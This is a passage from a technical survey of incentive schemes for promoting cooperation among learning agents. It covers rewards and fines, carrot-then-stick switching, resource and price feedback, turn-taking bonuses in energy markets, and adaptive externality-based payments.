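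Staying out is therefore better than playing among defectors, and the defectors leave. Once few agents are playing, cooperators who happen to meet earn 1.5, so cooperation returns. With no incentives, defectors then exploit the cooperators and the cycle starts again. A penalty budget just above 0.2 per player breaks the cycle because it makes universal cooperation stable against a few defectors. The population stays at universal cooperation once the cycle brings it close enough.

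If agents had to play, guaranteeing full cooperation would take a budget of 1 per player, five times as much. At 0.25 per player, a population whose agents can't leave must start with about 89% cooperators to reach full cooperation. If agents can leave, the population reaches it from any starting mix, as long as they occasionally explore. Sasaki and colleagues warn that this can be slow and involve violent swings between cooperation, defection and staying out.

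Letting players exit helps cooperation much less when the incentive is a reward, and it reduces cooperation when the budget is small. In the same example, a defector's average return is below the entry fee when fewer than one player in six cooperates. If rewards sustain less cooperation than that, everyone leaves. By Sasaki's formulas, this happens for budgets between 0.2 and about 0.28 per player, where compulsory play would have sustained some cooperation.

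Human players don't seem to follow this ranking. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) reports a modified public goods experiment in which punishment had the stronger effect on its own, but rewards had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that the option to leave, combined with rewards, leads people to expect better behaviour from others. Agents that learn only from payoffs don't start with such expectations, so the model may fit them better than it fits people, though neither study tested learning agents.

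The escape also depends on defection being worse than leaving. On the plain lattice, agents receive zero when everyone defects, the same as they would by staying out, so they would have no reason to leave unless playing reduced their payoff.

### First carrot, then stick

Rewards are strong when cooperators are few, and penalties are strong when defectors are few. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, combine them by putting a share w of the budget into rewards and the rest into penalties, and letting w depend on the cooperation rate. If a unit of spending changes payoffs equally either way, the gap on the lattice is:

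r − 5 + B{w[1 − (1 − g)⁵]/g + (1 − w)(1 − g⁵)/(1 − g)}

For a given g, this is a straight line in w, so the largest gap always comes from spending everything on whichever incentive is stronger at that moment. The two are equally strong at g = 0.5, which gives the switching rule:

- below 50% cooperation, spend the whole budget on rewards (w = 1);
- above 50%, spend the whole budget on penalties (w = 0).

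The switching point doesn't depend on r or on the size of the budget, but it moves if one incentive is more effective per unit spent. In groups of five, if penalties are 1.5 times as effective as rewards, the best point to switch is about 38% cooperation.

When rewards and penalties are equally effective, the combined incentive is weakest at the switch, where it is worth 1.94B. If 1.94B exceeds 5 − r, the gap is positive at every cooperation rate. The table gives the budget per agent that each scheme needs at r = 3.6.

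| Scheme | Universal defection is unstable above | Universal cooperation is stable above | Full cooperation from any start above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.28 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Penalties only | 1.40 | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| Rewards, then penalties | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Switching therefore roughly halves the budget that guarantees full cooperation. If the budget is too small, a population that starts in defection gets stuck at a mix of cooperators and defectors. At B = 0.5, the fraction of cooperators stops at 0.295, just as it would under rewards alone. Full cooperation is also stable at this budget, but a population would reach it only if the fraction of cooperators started above 0.705.

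Chen and colleagues conclude that a sudden switch is better than a gradual one, but the gradual rule they simulate moves in the wrong direction. It sets the share of the budget spent on rewards, w, equal to the cooperation rate, g, so it spends mostly on penalties when nearly everyone defects and mostly on rewards when nearly everyone cooperates. A gradual rule in the right direction would set w = 1 − g. This rule is weakest at 50% cooperation, where it provides 1.94B, the same as the sudden switch, so in a well-mixed population both need the same budget B to guarantee full cooperation. The sudden switch does better when the budget is small. At B = 0.5, cooperation stops at 0.295 under the sudden switch and at 0.22 under the gradual rule.

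The largest reported savings come when cooperation is already widespread. Chen and colleagues found that removing a single defector from a population of 10,000 cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties or the switching rule. Most of this difference comes from the number of groups that spend their budgets. A lone defector on the lattice belongs to five groups, so only those five spend their penalty budget. With rewards, all 10,000 groups keep paying, so each round costs 2,000 times as much. This ratio grows in proportion to the population.

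That comparison treats rewards as money lost, but cooperators receive that money. A fine in this model, by contrast, takes money from defectors and gives it to nobody. Chen and colleagues confirm that an equal tax on every agent could fund the rewards without changing the dynamics, because cooperators and defectors would pay the same amount.

Chen and colleagues also tested the rule on a lattice where agents copy their neighbours and the institution considers only cooperation within each neighbourhood. With r = 2 and the equivalent of B = 1.1, a single cooperator under rewards alone produced scattered clusters of cooperators that never took over. Under the switching rule, the same budget led to full cooperation, although cooperation would have stalled at about 31% in a well-mixed population. On the lattice, some neighbourhoods passed 50% cooperation while cooperators were still rare overall,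 and penalties then helped those clusters expand.

This explains why, in their tests, a local count established full cooperation more easily than a population-wide one. With a global count, the institution would keep giving rewards everywhere until half the population cooperated, even in neighbourhoods where penalties would already work better. The comparison is useful because it changes only the scope of the signal. The result may not carry over to Yang and colleagues' agents, because their shared network mixes cooperators and defectors across the grid and leaves few clusters for a local count to pick up.

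### Expected cost in finite populations

An institution can also fix the payment per agent and let the total vary. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, calculate the total for N agents who copy one another. The intensity of selection, β, determines how strongly payoffs affect whom they copy. At β = 0 payoffs have no effect, and at very high β agents almost always copy whoever earns more.

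The population starts with either one cooperator among defectors or one defector among cooperators, with equal probability, and changes until all agents are alike. Let n(i, j) be the expected number of steps that it spends with j cooperators if it starts with i. Paying each cooperator θ costs jθ at each of those steps, so the expected total is:

E(θ) = ½ Σ [n(1, j) + n(N − 1, j)] jθ

The sum runs from j = 1 to N − 1. For penalties, the number of defectors, N − j, replaces the final j.

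For a given θ, the total cost of incentives is high when selection is very weak, because agents copy almost at random and the population takes a long time to become uniform. With 100 agents, the total in Duong and Han's limits is about 51,800θ for either rewards or penalties. When selection is very strong and θ is more than large enough to give cooperators the higher payoff, rewards cost about 30,900θ and penalties about 25,900θ. Penalties cost less because the population then spends more of its time with few defectors than with few cooperators. If θ is too small to give cooperators the higher payoff, rewards cost less because the population spends more of its time with few cooperators.

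Selection strength also affects how much to pay each agent. Below a critical value of β, a larger θ never lowers total spending, so the cheapest policy is to pay the minimum that achieves the desired level of cooperation. Above the critical value, raising θ within a certain range lowers total spending because the population converts to cooperation faster.

The formula includes spending only until everyone cooperates, so it underestimates what rewards would cost with learning agents. Agents that explore would rediscover defection, so the institution would have to keep rewarding everyone who cooperates. Under penalties, it would only have to fine the few agents that defect while exploring.

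In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2023) let the institution either reward all the cooperators or fine all the defectors at each step, whichever is cheaper. Both options raise the relative payoff of cooperating by θ, so the choice affects the institution's cost but not how the population evolves. The mixed scheme therefore never costs more than rewards or penalties alone.

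If rewards and fines are equally efficient, the institution rewards below 50% cooperation and fines above it. Carrot-then-stick switches at the same point, but here switching lowers the cost of providing the same incentive. By Duong and colleagues' formulas, the mixed scheme costs about 13,800θ for 100 agents under very weak selection, 73% less than either incentive alone. The percentage saved grows with the population. Mixing stops helping only when one incentive is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, in which case the institution should always use the more efficient one.

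Another way to save is to pay cooperators only while their number is at or below a cut-off t. The cost formula stays the same except that the sum stops at t. In their 2024 analysis of cut-offs, Duong and colleagues also calculate the payment needed for the population to be at universal cooperation, instead of universal defection, at least a fraction ω of the time:

θ ≥ (1/t)[ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β + (N − 1)d]

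Here d is a cooperator's disadvantage before any reward. It is about 1.55 on the lattice's payoff scale for 100 agents at r = 3.6. With β = 1 and ω = 0.9, the required payment is 1.57 if the institution always pays, 3.10 if it stops at 50 cooperators, and 155 if it pays only a lone cooperator.

Those figures assume that new strategies appear so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform. With a cut-off at 50, this assumption is doubtful, because the population would stay near the cut-off for an extremely long time before becoming uniform.

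Duong and colleagues show that for t = 1, if the payment exceeds d, the expected cost grows without limit as selection becomes stronger. The payment keeps the lone cooperator cooperating, and another agent copies it. With two cooperators the payments stop, one of them switches back to defecting, and the payments resume. If the payment is below d, the cost stays near 101θ for 100 agents, but cooperation dies out.

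### Rules that respond to changes in cooperation

All these schemes require the institution to know roughly how much a cooperator loses by contributing. It wouldn't need to know this if it raised the reward when cooperation is low and lowered it when cooperation is high. Suppose it pays each cooperator b and changes b in proportion to a target rate minus g. In a population of defectors, b keeps rising until it exceeds 5 − r. Universal defection therefore can't last if agents explore a little and b is allowed to exceed 5 − r.

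Keeping cooperation at the target is harder. When cooperation first climbs to the target, b is still above 5 − r, so cooperation overshoots. By the time it falls back to the target, b is too low and cooperation undershoots. Under replicator dynamics, these swings continue forever at the same size. A delay in measuring g would make them grow. Exploration would dampen them, as would adding a reward that falls immediately as g rises, such as a fixed budget shared among cooperators.

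Another possibility is to compare each group with the whole population. For example, a designer could multiply a group's r by 1 + a(local rate − g), where the local rate is the fraction of the group that cooperates and a sets the strength of the effect. Groups that cooperate more than average then get a better return on their contributions. In a well-mixed population the payoff gap becomes:

r − 5 + (ar/5)(1 + 3g)

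When everyone makes the same choice, every group matches the average and the multiplier is 1. The signal disappears at both extremes, as it does under the global cooperation constraint, but the incentive remains because a single agent that changes its action moves its own groups above or below the average. At r = 3.6, universal cooperation is stable when a is above 0.49, and universal defection is stable until a reaches 1.94. At a = 1, both are stable and the threshold between them is 0.31.

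An incentive can also apply only above or only below a critical cooperation rate, and this choice matters most. A reward larger than 5 − r that applies only below the critical rate works like a cut-off and makes universal defection unstable. If the same reward applies only above the critical rate, universal cooperation becomes stable but universal defection stays stable too, and the critical rate is the threshold between them. The second version might appeal to an institution that wants to reward only success, but it can't start cooperation in a population of defectors.

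### When those who enforce cooperation are also targets

So far the institution has been the only source of incentives. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), agents can also reward and punish one another, and the institution can reward or fine agents whose strategy is to do so. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example (5, 3, 1 and 0). Besides plain cooperators and defectors, there are punishers and rewarders, who cooperate and also give up some of their own payoff. Punishers do this to reduce a defector's payoff, and rewarders do it to increase a cooperator's.

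Nguyen and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a grid who copied their neighbours. An institution raised or lowered the payoffs of the types it targeted by 1, regardless of how common those types were, so the incentive wasn't a population-level signal.

Rewarding plain cooperators alone did no better than having no institution, and in some runs cooperation declined faster. Rewarding punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, worked best. A subsidy for plain cooperators gives them an advantage over the agents who give up some of their own payoff to discourage defection. The subsidy was also small compared with the 2 an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the experiment doesn't show that larger rewards for cooperation would fail.

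Fines had the opposite ranking. Fining defectors was the only policy that reliably increased cooperation, while fining punishers drove it almost to zero, below its level without an institution. An authority might fine punishers if it regarded private punishment as vigilantism. Once punishers and rewarders are both gone, defectors outcompete the remaining plain cooperators.

When punishing or rewarding another agent reduced an agent's own payoff by 0.6 and changed the other agent's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation fell to about zero whichever types the institution targeted. When the other agent's payoff changed by 3, fining defectors slowed the decline, but less than a third of the initial cooperation remained at the end. Defectors survived in every outcome on the grid.

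The payoffs help explain why defection is so persistent. In a well-mixed population of defectors, each defector earns 1. A plain cooperator or a rewarder earns only any subsidy it receives, and a punisher earns any subsidy minus the cost of punishing. With a subsidy of 1, plain cooperators and rewarders earn as much as defectors, but punishers earn less. To make universal defection unstable by subsidizing only punishers, the institution would have to give each one more than 1 plus the cost of punishing.

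An institution that observes only the number of cooperators can't target punishers, rewarders and plain cooperators separately, because all three count as cooperating. Rewarding all three was still among the better policies, though somewhat worse than rewarding only punishers and rewarders. The cooperation rate also may not show which types remain. When the institution rewarded only punishers, total cooperation rose but plain cooperators died out. Defectors never disappeared, and many of the surviving agents kept punishing them, which lowered the payoffs of both. Rewarders did less to keep cooperation high but more for total welfare, because a reward can add more to the recipient's payoff than it takes from the giver's.

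## Signals carried by a shared resource or a price

An institution that rewards cooperators has to identify them, but a shared resource or a price can reflect a population's behavior without anyone tracking individuals. Fish become scarce when boats take too many, and electricity becomes expensive when many households use it at once. Agents then respond to a quantity that their own actions change. The stock of fish also depends on past catches, which can make cooperation rise and collapse repeatedly.

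### A resource that lags behind cooperation

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, add an equation for the resource to replicator dynamics. They call the result a feedback-evolving game. Let s be the stock, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). The two equations are:

rate of change of g = g(1 − g) × payoff gap

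rate of change of s = v × s(1 − s) × [θg − (1 − g)]

The payoff gap now depends on the stock as well as on the cooperation rate. Defectors deplete the stock, and cooperators restore it θ times as fast. The parameter v is how fast the stock changes relative to behaviour.

In the main example, a full stock gives the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the tit-for-tat example (5, 3, 1 and 0), so defecting has the higher payoff. At an empty stock the two actions swap payoffs, so cooperating has the higher payoff. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of these two cases, and the payoff for cooperating minus the payoff for defecting is (1 + g)(1 − 2s). With θ = 2, the stock grows whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

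Suppose that 90% of agents cooperate, the stock is at 0.1, and v = 1. The equations then produce this cycle:

1. Cooperating earns 1.52 more than defecting, so cooperation rises, and the stock rises with it.
2. When the stock reaches one half, the gap is zero and cooperation peaks at 96%. That is far more than the third needed to maintain the stock, so the stock keeps growing and defecting starts to pay more.
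3. Cooperation falls. The stock still grows until cooperation is down to one third, by which time it is 98% full.
4. The stock shrinks, but defecting pays more until it is back at one half. By then, fewer than 1% of agents cooperate.
5. Cooperating pays more again, but cooperators are so rare that the stock drops to 2% before they number a third of the population. Both then rise to where they started.

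Cooperation overshoots because the agents respond to the stock, which takes time to reflect their actions. The cycle repeats forever at the same size. Over a full cycle, the cooperation rate averages exactly one third, the same as at the resting point in the middle.

The lag alone can keep cooperation from settling under an otherwise good incentive. On the lattice at r = 3.6, a bonus of 2.8(1 − g), which falls as g rises, brings cooperation to one half from any start. If the designer can't observe g and instead pays 2.8(1 − s), where s is a stock that grows when more than half the agents cooperate, the gap becomes 1.4(1 − 2s). With half the agents cooperating at first and the stock starting at 0.2, cooperation then swings between 16% and 84% indefinitely (again with v = 1).

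A signal in which past behaviour counts for less over time avoids this. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) studies resources that renew or decay by themselves, such as fish that breed or pollution that breaks down. In the simplest version, s changes at a rate proportional to g − s, which makes it a running average of recent cooperation. With the same bonus of 2.8(1 − s), cooperation settles at one half however quickly s adjusts, although a longer average makes the swings die out more slowly. A designer who must use a delayed measure would therefore do better with a running average than with a stock that changes only through the agents' actions.

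### When swings grow or die out

Whether the swings grow depends on who gains most from changing behaviour. Tilman and colleagues distinguish the incentive to lead a change from the incentive to follow one. At a full stock, an agent can be the first to defect or can join a population of defectors. At an empty stock, it can be the first to cooperate or can join a population of cooperators. In Weitz and colleagues' model, when all four changes pay, the swings grow if

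gain from joining defectors × gain from joining cooperators > gain from defecting first × gain from cooperating first

In their basic example, the two products are equal, so the swings stay the same size. In another, the products are 0.375 and 0.125, and the swings grow, so the population spends longer and longer near each extreme, such as universal cooperation with a full stock, before it jumps to the next. In a third, the products are 1.5 and 2.85, and the population settles at a mixture with a partly full stock.

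Cycles of this kind need an incentive to switch strategies that grows as others switch. Tilman and colleagues found no cycles in the basic model of harvesting a common resource. When fish are plentiful, a boat earns more by fishing harder, and when they are scarce, the extra effort costs more than the extra catch is worth. The gain is the same whether the other boats fish hard or not, so boats that switch first have the same incentive as those that follow, and the model settles into a stable mix of light and heavy fishing. Letting the market price fall as the catch grows didn't produce cycles either, because the price affects every boat in the same way.

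### Depletion can still be a trap

Universal defection is unstable in these examples because scarcity makes cooperating pay. Without that, resource feedback may not help at all. Weitz and colleagues keep defection profitable at a full stock and vary the payoffs at an empty one:

- If defecting also pays more at an empty stock, whatever the others do, the population ends in universal defection with the resource depleted.
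- The same thing happens if cooperating at an empty stock pays only when most others cooperate. Even a population of cooperators ends up there. It restores the resource, the full resource makes defecting pay, and the defectors then deplete it. By that time too few cooperators remain to make cooperating worthwhile.
- If cooperating at an empty stock pays only when few others do it, the population may settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors who share a resource that never recovers.

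In this model, depletion is avoided only if the first cooperator among defectors earns more than the defectors do when the stock is empty. A bonus has to meet the same condition at g = 0.

A healthier resource doesn't create an incentive to cooperate if defectors benefit from it just as much. In *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2018), cooperation raises the reward for mutual cooperation and the payoff from exploiting a cooperator by the same percentage. In a well-mixed population, universal defection remains the only stable state however strong this effect is.

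On a grid where agents copy their neighbours, the same feedback raised cooperation considerably, because clusters of cooperators gained more from it than defectors did. But the last defectors disappeared extremely slowly, because a lone defector surrounded by cooperators earned so much that its neighbours copied it. Agents that learn from their own rewards would probably avoid this delay. In Szolnoki and Chen's example of the delay, a lone defector earned 28.8 from its four neighbours but would have earned 44 by cooperating, because its own choice counts towards the local cooperation level that sets its payoffs.

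### Fines at a full or an empty stock

An institution might fine defectors while the resource is still healthy or wait until it is nearly gone. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares the two policies in a game where defecting yields a higher payoff at every resource level. Without a fine, the whole population always ends up defecting and the resource is depleted.

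Let F be the full fine. Under the early policy a defector pays sF, so the fine shrinks as the stock runs out. Under the late policy it pays (1 − s)F, so the fine shrinks as the stock recovers. ("Early" and "late" refer to the state of the resource, not to dates.) What a defector earns beyond a cooperator, before any fine, is:

- a at a full stock, when the others cooperate;
- b at a full stock, when the others defect;
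- c at an empty stock, when the others cooperate;
- d at an empty stock, when the others defect.

The first two rows of the table give Cao and colleagues' conditions. The third follows from the same equations if every defector pays F at every stock level.

| Fine | Universal defection, resource depleted | Universal cooperation, resource full |
|---|---|---|
| Early, sF | always stable | stable if F > a |
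| Late, (1 − s)F | unstable if F > d | never stable |
| Constant, F | unstable if F > d | stable if F > a |

An early fine can make full cooperation stable, but it can't restore cooperation once the population has depleted its resource, because the fine is then zero. In one example, a population that started with 90% cooperation and a stock of 0.7 reached full cooperation, while one that started with 35% cooperation and a stock of 0.3 collapsed. Cao and colleagues note that only very favourable starting points lead to cooperation. This is partly because they set θ = 0.2, so the stock shrinks unless more than 83% of the population cooperates. If the resource recovered more easily, more starting points should lead to cooperation.

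Late fines have more complicated effects. In another example, where a and d are 1.5 and b and c are 1, the state in which everyone defects and the resource is depleted is stable if F is below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 2.5, no state is stable, and the population swings ever more widely. Above 2.5, the population settles at a mixture.

The change at a fine of 2.5 is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting point switches between stable and unstable as a setting passes a critical value, and cycles appear around it. Cao and colleagues give the critical fine as (ad − bc)/(a − b). *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026) describes two common forms, one with a stable cycle that draws in nearby populations and one with an unstable cycle that populations move away from. Cao and colleagues' model is a borderline case, where the closed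 cycles exist only if the fine is exactly 2.5. An institution would therefore be much more likely to see growing or shrinking swings than a regular cycle.

Cao and colleagues conclude that penalties should come early, partly because late fines often leave the resource in poor condition. In one of their examples, with a = c = 1.5, b = 1 and d = 0.5, a late fine of 1 leaves half the population cooperating but the resource completely depleted. Their formula gives a stock of only 11% at a fine of 1.5 but 54% at a fine of 3, so the poor results come from small fines as much as from late ones. A large late fine can also bring a population back from depletion, which an early one cannot do.

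The comparison also leaves out the simplest policy, a constant fine. In the example with the Hopf bifurcation, a defector's advantage never exceeds 1.5, so a constant fine slightly above 1.5 would make cooperation the better choice at every stock level. It would lead to full cooperation with a full resource from any start, provided that agents explore a little. The early fine achieves this only from a good start, and the late fine doesn't achieve it at all. As with the lattice bonuses, an incentive tied to the state of the system vanishes at one of the extremes, where it may be needed.

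### How fast the signal should respond

Weitz and colleagues found that the speed of the resource does not affect whether the swings in their model grow or die out. Tilman and colleagues explain that this is because the resource in that model changes only through the agents' actions. When a resource renews or decays by itself, cycles require slow feedback. In one of their examples, the population has a resting point at about 58% cooperation. By their equations, this point is stable when the resource's speed, v, is above about 0.065, and a lasting cycle replaces it at lower speeds.

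A fast response also helps in a public goods game. *Evolutionary dynamics of group cooperation with asymmetrical environmental feedback* (Shao, Wang and Fu, 2019) gives cooperators and defectors different enhancement factors. The defectors' factor is fixed, while the cooperators' factor falls when cooperators as a group earn too much compared with defectors and rises when they earn too little. The population has a resting point at a cooperation rate of θ/(1 + θ), where θ sets how heavily the rule weights the defectors' earnings.

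Swings around this point die out only if the cooperators' factor adjusts faster than a critical speed. Below that speed, they grow until everyone cooperates or everyone defects. In groups of four with θ = 2, cooperation can settle at two thirds. If the defectors' factor is 0.5, the critical speed is 14/11, so the cooperators' factor must adjust somewhat faster than behaviour does. If the defectors' factor is 1.5, the paper's formula gives 2/7 (printed as 2/9), so a much slower adjustment is enough.

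Universal defection remains stable however fast the feedback is, because the cooperators' factor never exceeds the group size and a lone cooperator therefore always gets back less than it contributes. Fast feedback can keep a population near the mixture, but it can't start cooperation where there is none.

In *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) add an outside disturbance, a periodic change in the value of contributions, like a business cycle. They find that cooperation can then keep cycling even with fast feedback, under which it would otherwise have settled.

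A reporting delay can also cause cycles when there is no shared resource. In Quetti, Civilini and colleagues' *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025), payoffs depend directly on the cooperation rate at an earlier time. A stable mixture persists when the delay is short, but gives way to lasting oscillations when the delay is long enough.

The same method shows how old the count of cooperators can be before a falling bonus no longer keeps the mixture stable. With r = 3.6 and a bonus of 2.8(1 − g), the mixture at one half stays stable as long as the count is less than about 2.24 time units old. In that time, a constant payoff gap of 1.4 would raise cooperation from 17% to 83%. A count that is a few training steps old should therefore do little harm unless the agents learn very quickly.

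Two other studies show the risks of a fast-changing resource. *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025) reports that a faster response widens the swings in the environment while the range of cooperation barely changes. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Hua and Liu (2026) place Q-learners, which learn from their own rewards, on a network and let their average behaviour change a shared resource. They find that a resource that responds quickly can run out before the agents have adapted, while a slower one leaves time for both to recover. Under their update rule, a resource at exactly zero stays there, because its growth is proportional to what is left.

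These findings are compatible. Fast feedback is good when the signal can recover as quickly as it changed, like a bonus computed by a designer, but dangerous when the signal is a real stock that can run out. Policy-gradient learners also change very slowly once they rarely cooperate. A fish stock that seems slow compared with learning in a mixed population could therefore collapse long before a population that mostly defects changes its behaviour.

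### A price that reflects total demand

A price can follow demand immediately, without the lag of a resource stock, but it may still give each agent too little reason to cooperate. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies households that let software agents schedule their appliances.

In one example, two households each want to run an appliance that draws 5 kilowatts for ten hours, and both prefer the same starting time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when one appliance is running and $10 when both are. Each hour a household shifts its appliance from the preferred time costs it $30 in inconvenience.

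If both start at the preferred time, each pays $500, or $1,000 in total. If one waits ten hours, both pay $250 for electricity and the one that waited also bears $300 of inconvenience, so the total is $800. Yet neither household gains by moving. Each hour's delay saves it $25 on electricity, which is less than the $30 of inconvenience. The delay also saves the other household $25, but the one that moves gets nothing for that. (A toll that charged each household for the cost it adds to the other's bill would make moving worthwhile.)

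The households could take turns. Perera and colleagues study this in a simplified repeated game, where a continuation probability gives the chance that another round follows. The household that runs alone at the preferred time has a cost of 0. Two households that run together at that time have a cost of 1 each, and one that moves away alone has a cost of 1.5 in the main simulations. Three strategies matter:

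- always run at the preferred time;
- start at the preferred time, then copy the other household's last choice;
- start away from it, then copy.

When a household that uses the second strategy meets one that uses the third, they alternate. Their average cost is 0.75, compared with 1 if both always choose the preferred time. Alternating is an equilibrium of the repeated game if the continuation probability is above 0.5.

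### A bonus that changes the basins

To encourage turn-taking, Perera and colleagues add an internal bonus to the agents' training reward. An agent receives it only if three conditions hold:

- it has cooperated, meaning that it accepted a higher cost than its best available schedule would have given it, and this lowered the price for others;
- its own cost is below its average;
- the population's cost is below its average.

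The agent needs data on total demand and the resulting prices, but not on the other households' preferences or appliances. The bonus is larger when the agent gave up more by cooperating.

Perera and colleagues simulated two populations whose members play against each other, starting from 1,000 random mixtures of the three strategies. Without the bonus, most runs at a continuation probability of 0.51 ended with everyone at the preferred time, while more runs ended in turn-taking at 0.95. With the bonus, the populations converged to turn-taking at both probabilities.

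The pure equilibria are the same with and without the bonus at these values, but the basins are very different. The difference comes from the payoffs. If nobody in the other population starts away from the preferred time, an agent gains by starting away only if enough of its possible partners will copy it. The table gives the share of copiers it needs.

| Continuation probability | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
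|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.5% |

If everyone always runs at the preferred time, the bonus is zero, so this remains an equilibrium. But among such households, an agent that copies earns as much as the rest, so a little exploration could produce the few copiers needed to make it worthwhile to start at other times. The non-cooperative outcome is therefore much easier to leave than universal defection under the global cooperation constraint, where the first cooperators are worse off.

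The bonus achieves this partly because it is so large. At a continuation probability of 0.51, it is worth 49 units per round, while the largest cost in the game is 2.5. The simulations don't show how well a smaller bonus would work.

With the bonus, costs fell by about 25% in the setting where moving away costs 1.5. The 25% covers only the costs of congestion and inconvenience, not the whole electricity bill, because the simplified game counts running alone at the preferred time as free. If one unit of cost were $250, as in the two-household example, each household's total would fall from $500 to about $438, or by 12.5%.

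In the simulations, two households receive the bonus whenever they take turns. In the learning algorithm, the bonus instead depends on how each agent's cost compares with a moving average of its earlier costs. Once a household settles into steady turn-taking, its cost is no longer below that average, so the bonus should fade. Losing the bonus does no harm when turn-taking is an equilibrium without it. This is an advantage over the lattice game, where cooperation below r = 5 needs a permanent bonus. At continuation probabilities below 0.5, however, turn-taking would need the bonus to continue.

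### When only some households adopt

Adoption of such software would be voluntary, so Perera and colleagues also let a population with the bonus play against one without it. Both had lower costs than when neither had the bonus, so a population doesn't lose by adopting the bonus first. At low continuation probabilities, however, the non-adopters gained more, because the adopters were more likely to start away from the preferred time.

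The difference between the two households' savings can be large. At a continuation probability of 0.51, the adopter, which starts away, has an average cost of 0.993, less than 1% below the original cost of 1. Its non-adopting partner has an average cost of 0.507, a saving of nearly half. At 0.95 the costs are 0.769 and 0.731, because the order matters less when the game is likely to continue for many rounds.

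Free-riding on this scale could keep adoption very low. Suppose households are paired at random and choose whether to adopt by comparing their real costs. Suppose also that an adopter always moves first for a non-adopter, that two adopters are equally likely to take either role, and that two non-adopters never coordinate. At 0.51, adoption would settle at about 2.6% of households. Above that share, a household would do better by leaving the first move to others. Costs would be only about 1.3% below the original level, compared with 25% if everyone adopted.

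Under the same assumptions, adoption would reach 92% at a continuation probability of 0.95. This estimate is less reliable, because non-adopters often learn to take turns by themselves when the game is likely to continue, which reduces the benefit of adopting. Perera and colleagues take the cost reductions for both sides as evidence that partial adoption is viable. It is viable in that the first adopters don't lose, but the simulations fix who adopts, so they don't show that adoption would spread. A supplier could reduce free-riding by having its agents alternate which household moves first, or by giving adopters a small discount.

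### Tests with learning agents

Perera and colleagues tested the bonus on learning agents only in pairs. With one appliance each, the agents learned to take turns, and total cost dropped. With two appliances each, the game had two equilibria, and the bonus helped the agents find the cheaper one more often. When an agent qualified for the bonus, its training reward weighted the bonus at 99% and its actual cost at 1%, so these tests also used a very strong incentive.

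The experiments with larger groups did not include the bonus. Over 130 test days with different numbers of households, selfish learners did much worse than a central planner. With six households, their highest cost was more than double the planner's highest. These results show how much coordination could help, but not whether the bonus would achieve it.

When only two agents share a signal based on total demand, each can subtract its own use to see exactly what the other did, and so can copy the other's last choice. In a group of 1,000 households, an agent can't work out from total demand who moved, and one appliance barely changes the price. An agent that moved would find it hard to tell whether others had followed or the price just happened to be low that day. Perera and colleagues suggest using statistical analysis of demand and prices to detect mutual cooperation, and they note that households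 may not all be learning at the same time. Testing the bonus with dozens of households, some of them non-adopters, would show whether turn-taking survives when agents can no longer identify a partner.

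## Incentives adjusted toward a chosen outcome

In the two-household electricity example, delaying an appliance cost one household a net $5 an hour and saved the other $25. If a planner paid the first household $25 an hour to delay, it would gain $20 an hour, equal to the combined gain from the delay, and so would have a reason to do it. With the bonuses and fines discussed so far, a designer fixes a formula, which then determines where the population settles. A planner can instead choose the outcome, such as the lowest total cost, and keep adjusting the payments until the agents reach it.

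### Paying agents for their effect on others

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, gave a rule for doing this while the agents are still learning. It uses each agent's externality, the effect of a small change in its behaviour on everyone else:

externality = change in the cost to society − change in the agent's own cost

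Two updates run side by side. With x for the agents' strategies, p for their payment rates and e(x) for their externalities, the updates are:

new x = (1 − γ)x + γ f(x, p)

new p = (1 − β)p + β e(x)

In the first update, each agent moves its strategy a fraction γ of the way toward f(x, p), its response to the others' strategies and the current payments. In the second, the planner moves each agent's payment rate a fraction β of the way toward that agent's current externality. A positive rate is a tax and a negative rate is a subsidy. The planner moves more slowly than the agents, so they can treat the payments as nearly constant.

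When both updates stop changing, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium of the game with payments, and each agent's payment rate equals its externality. An agent's own marginal cost plus its externality is the marginal cost to society. So if an agent can't lower its own cost, including payments, by a small change in behaviour, it can't lower society's cost that way either. If the social cost is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, changing several agents' behaviour at once can't lower it either, so the equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost.

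That doesn't guarantee that the system gets there. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, prove convergence under four conditions:

- Both step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that their sums grow without limit but fast enough that the sums of their squares don't. The ratio β/γ also goes to zero. At step k, for example, γ could be k^−0.6 and β could be k^−0.9.
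- If the planner held the payments fixed, the agents would learn their way to the equilibrium, and there is only one.
- If the agents were always at equilibrium, the payments would settle at their optimal values. When this holds only for payments that start near those values, convergence is local too.
- Strategies and payments stay within bounds.

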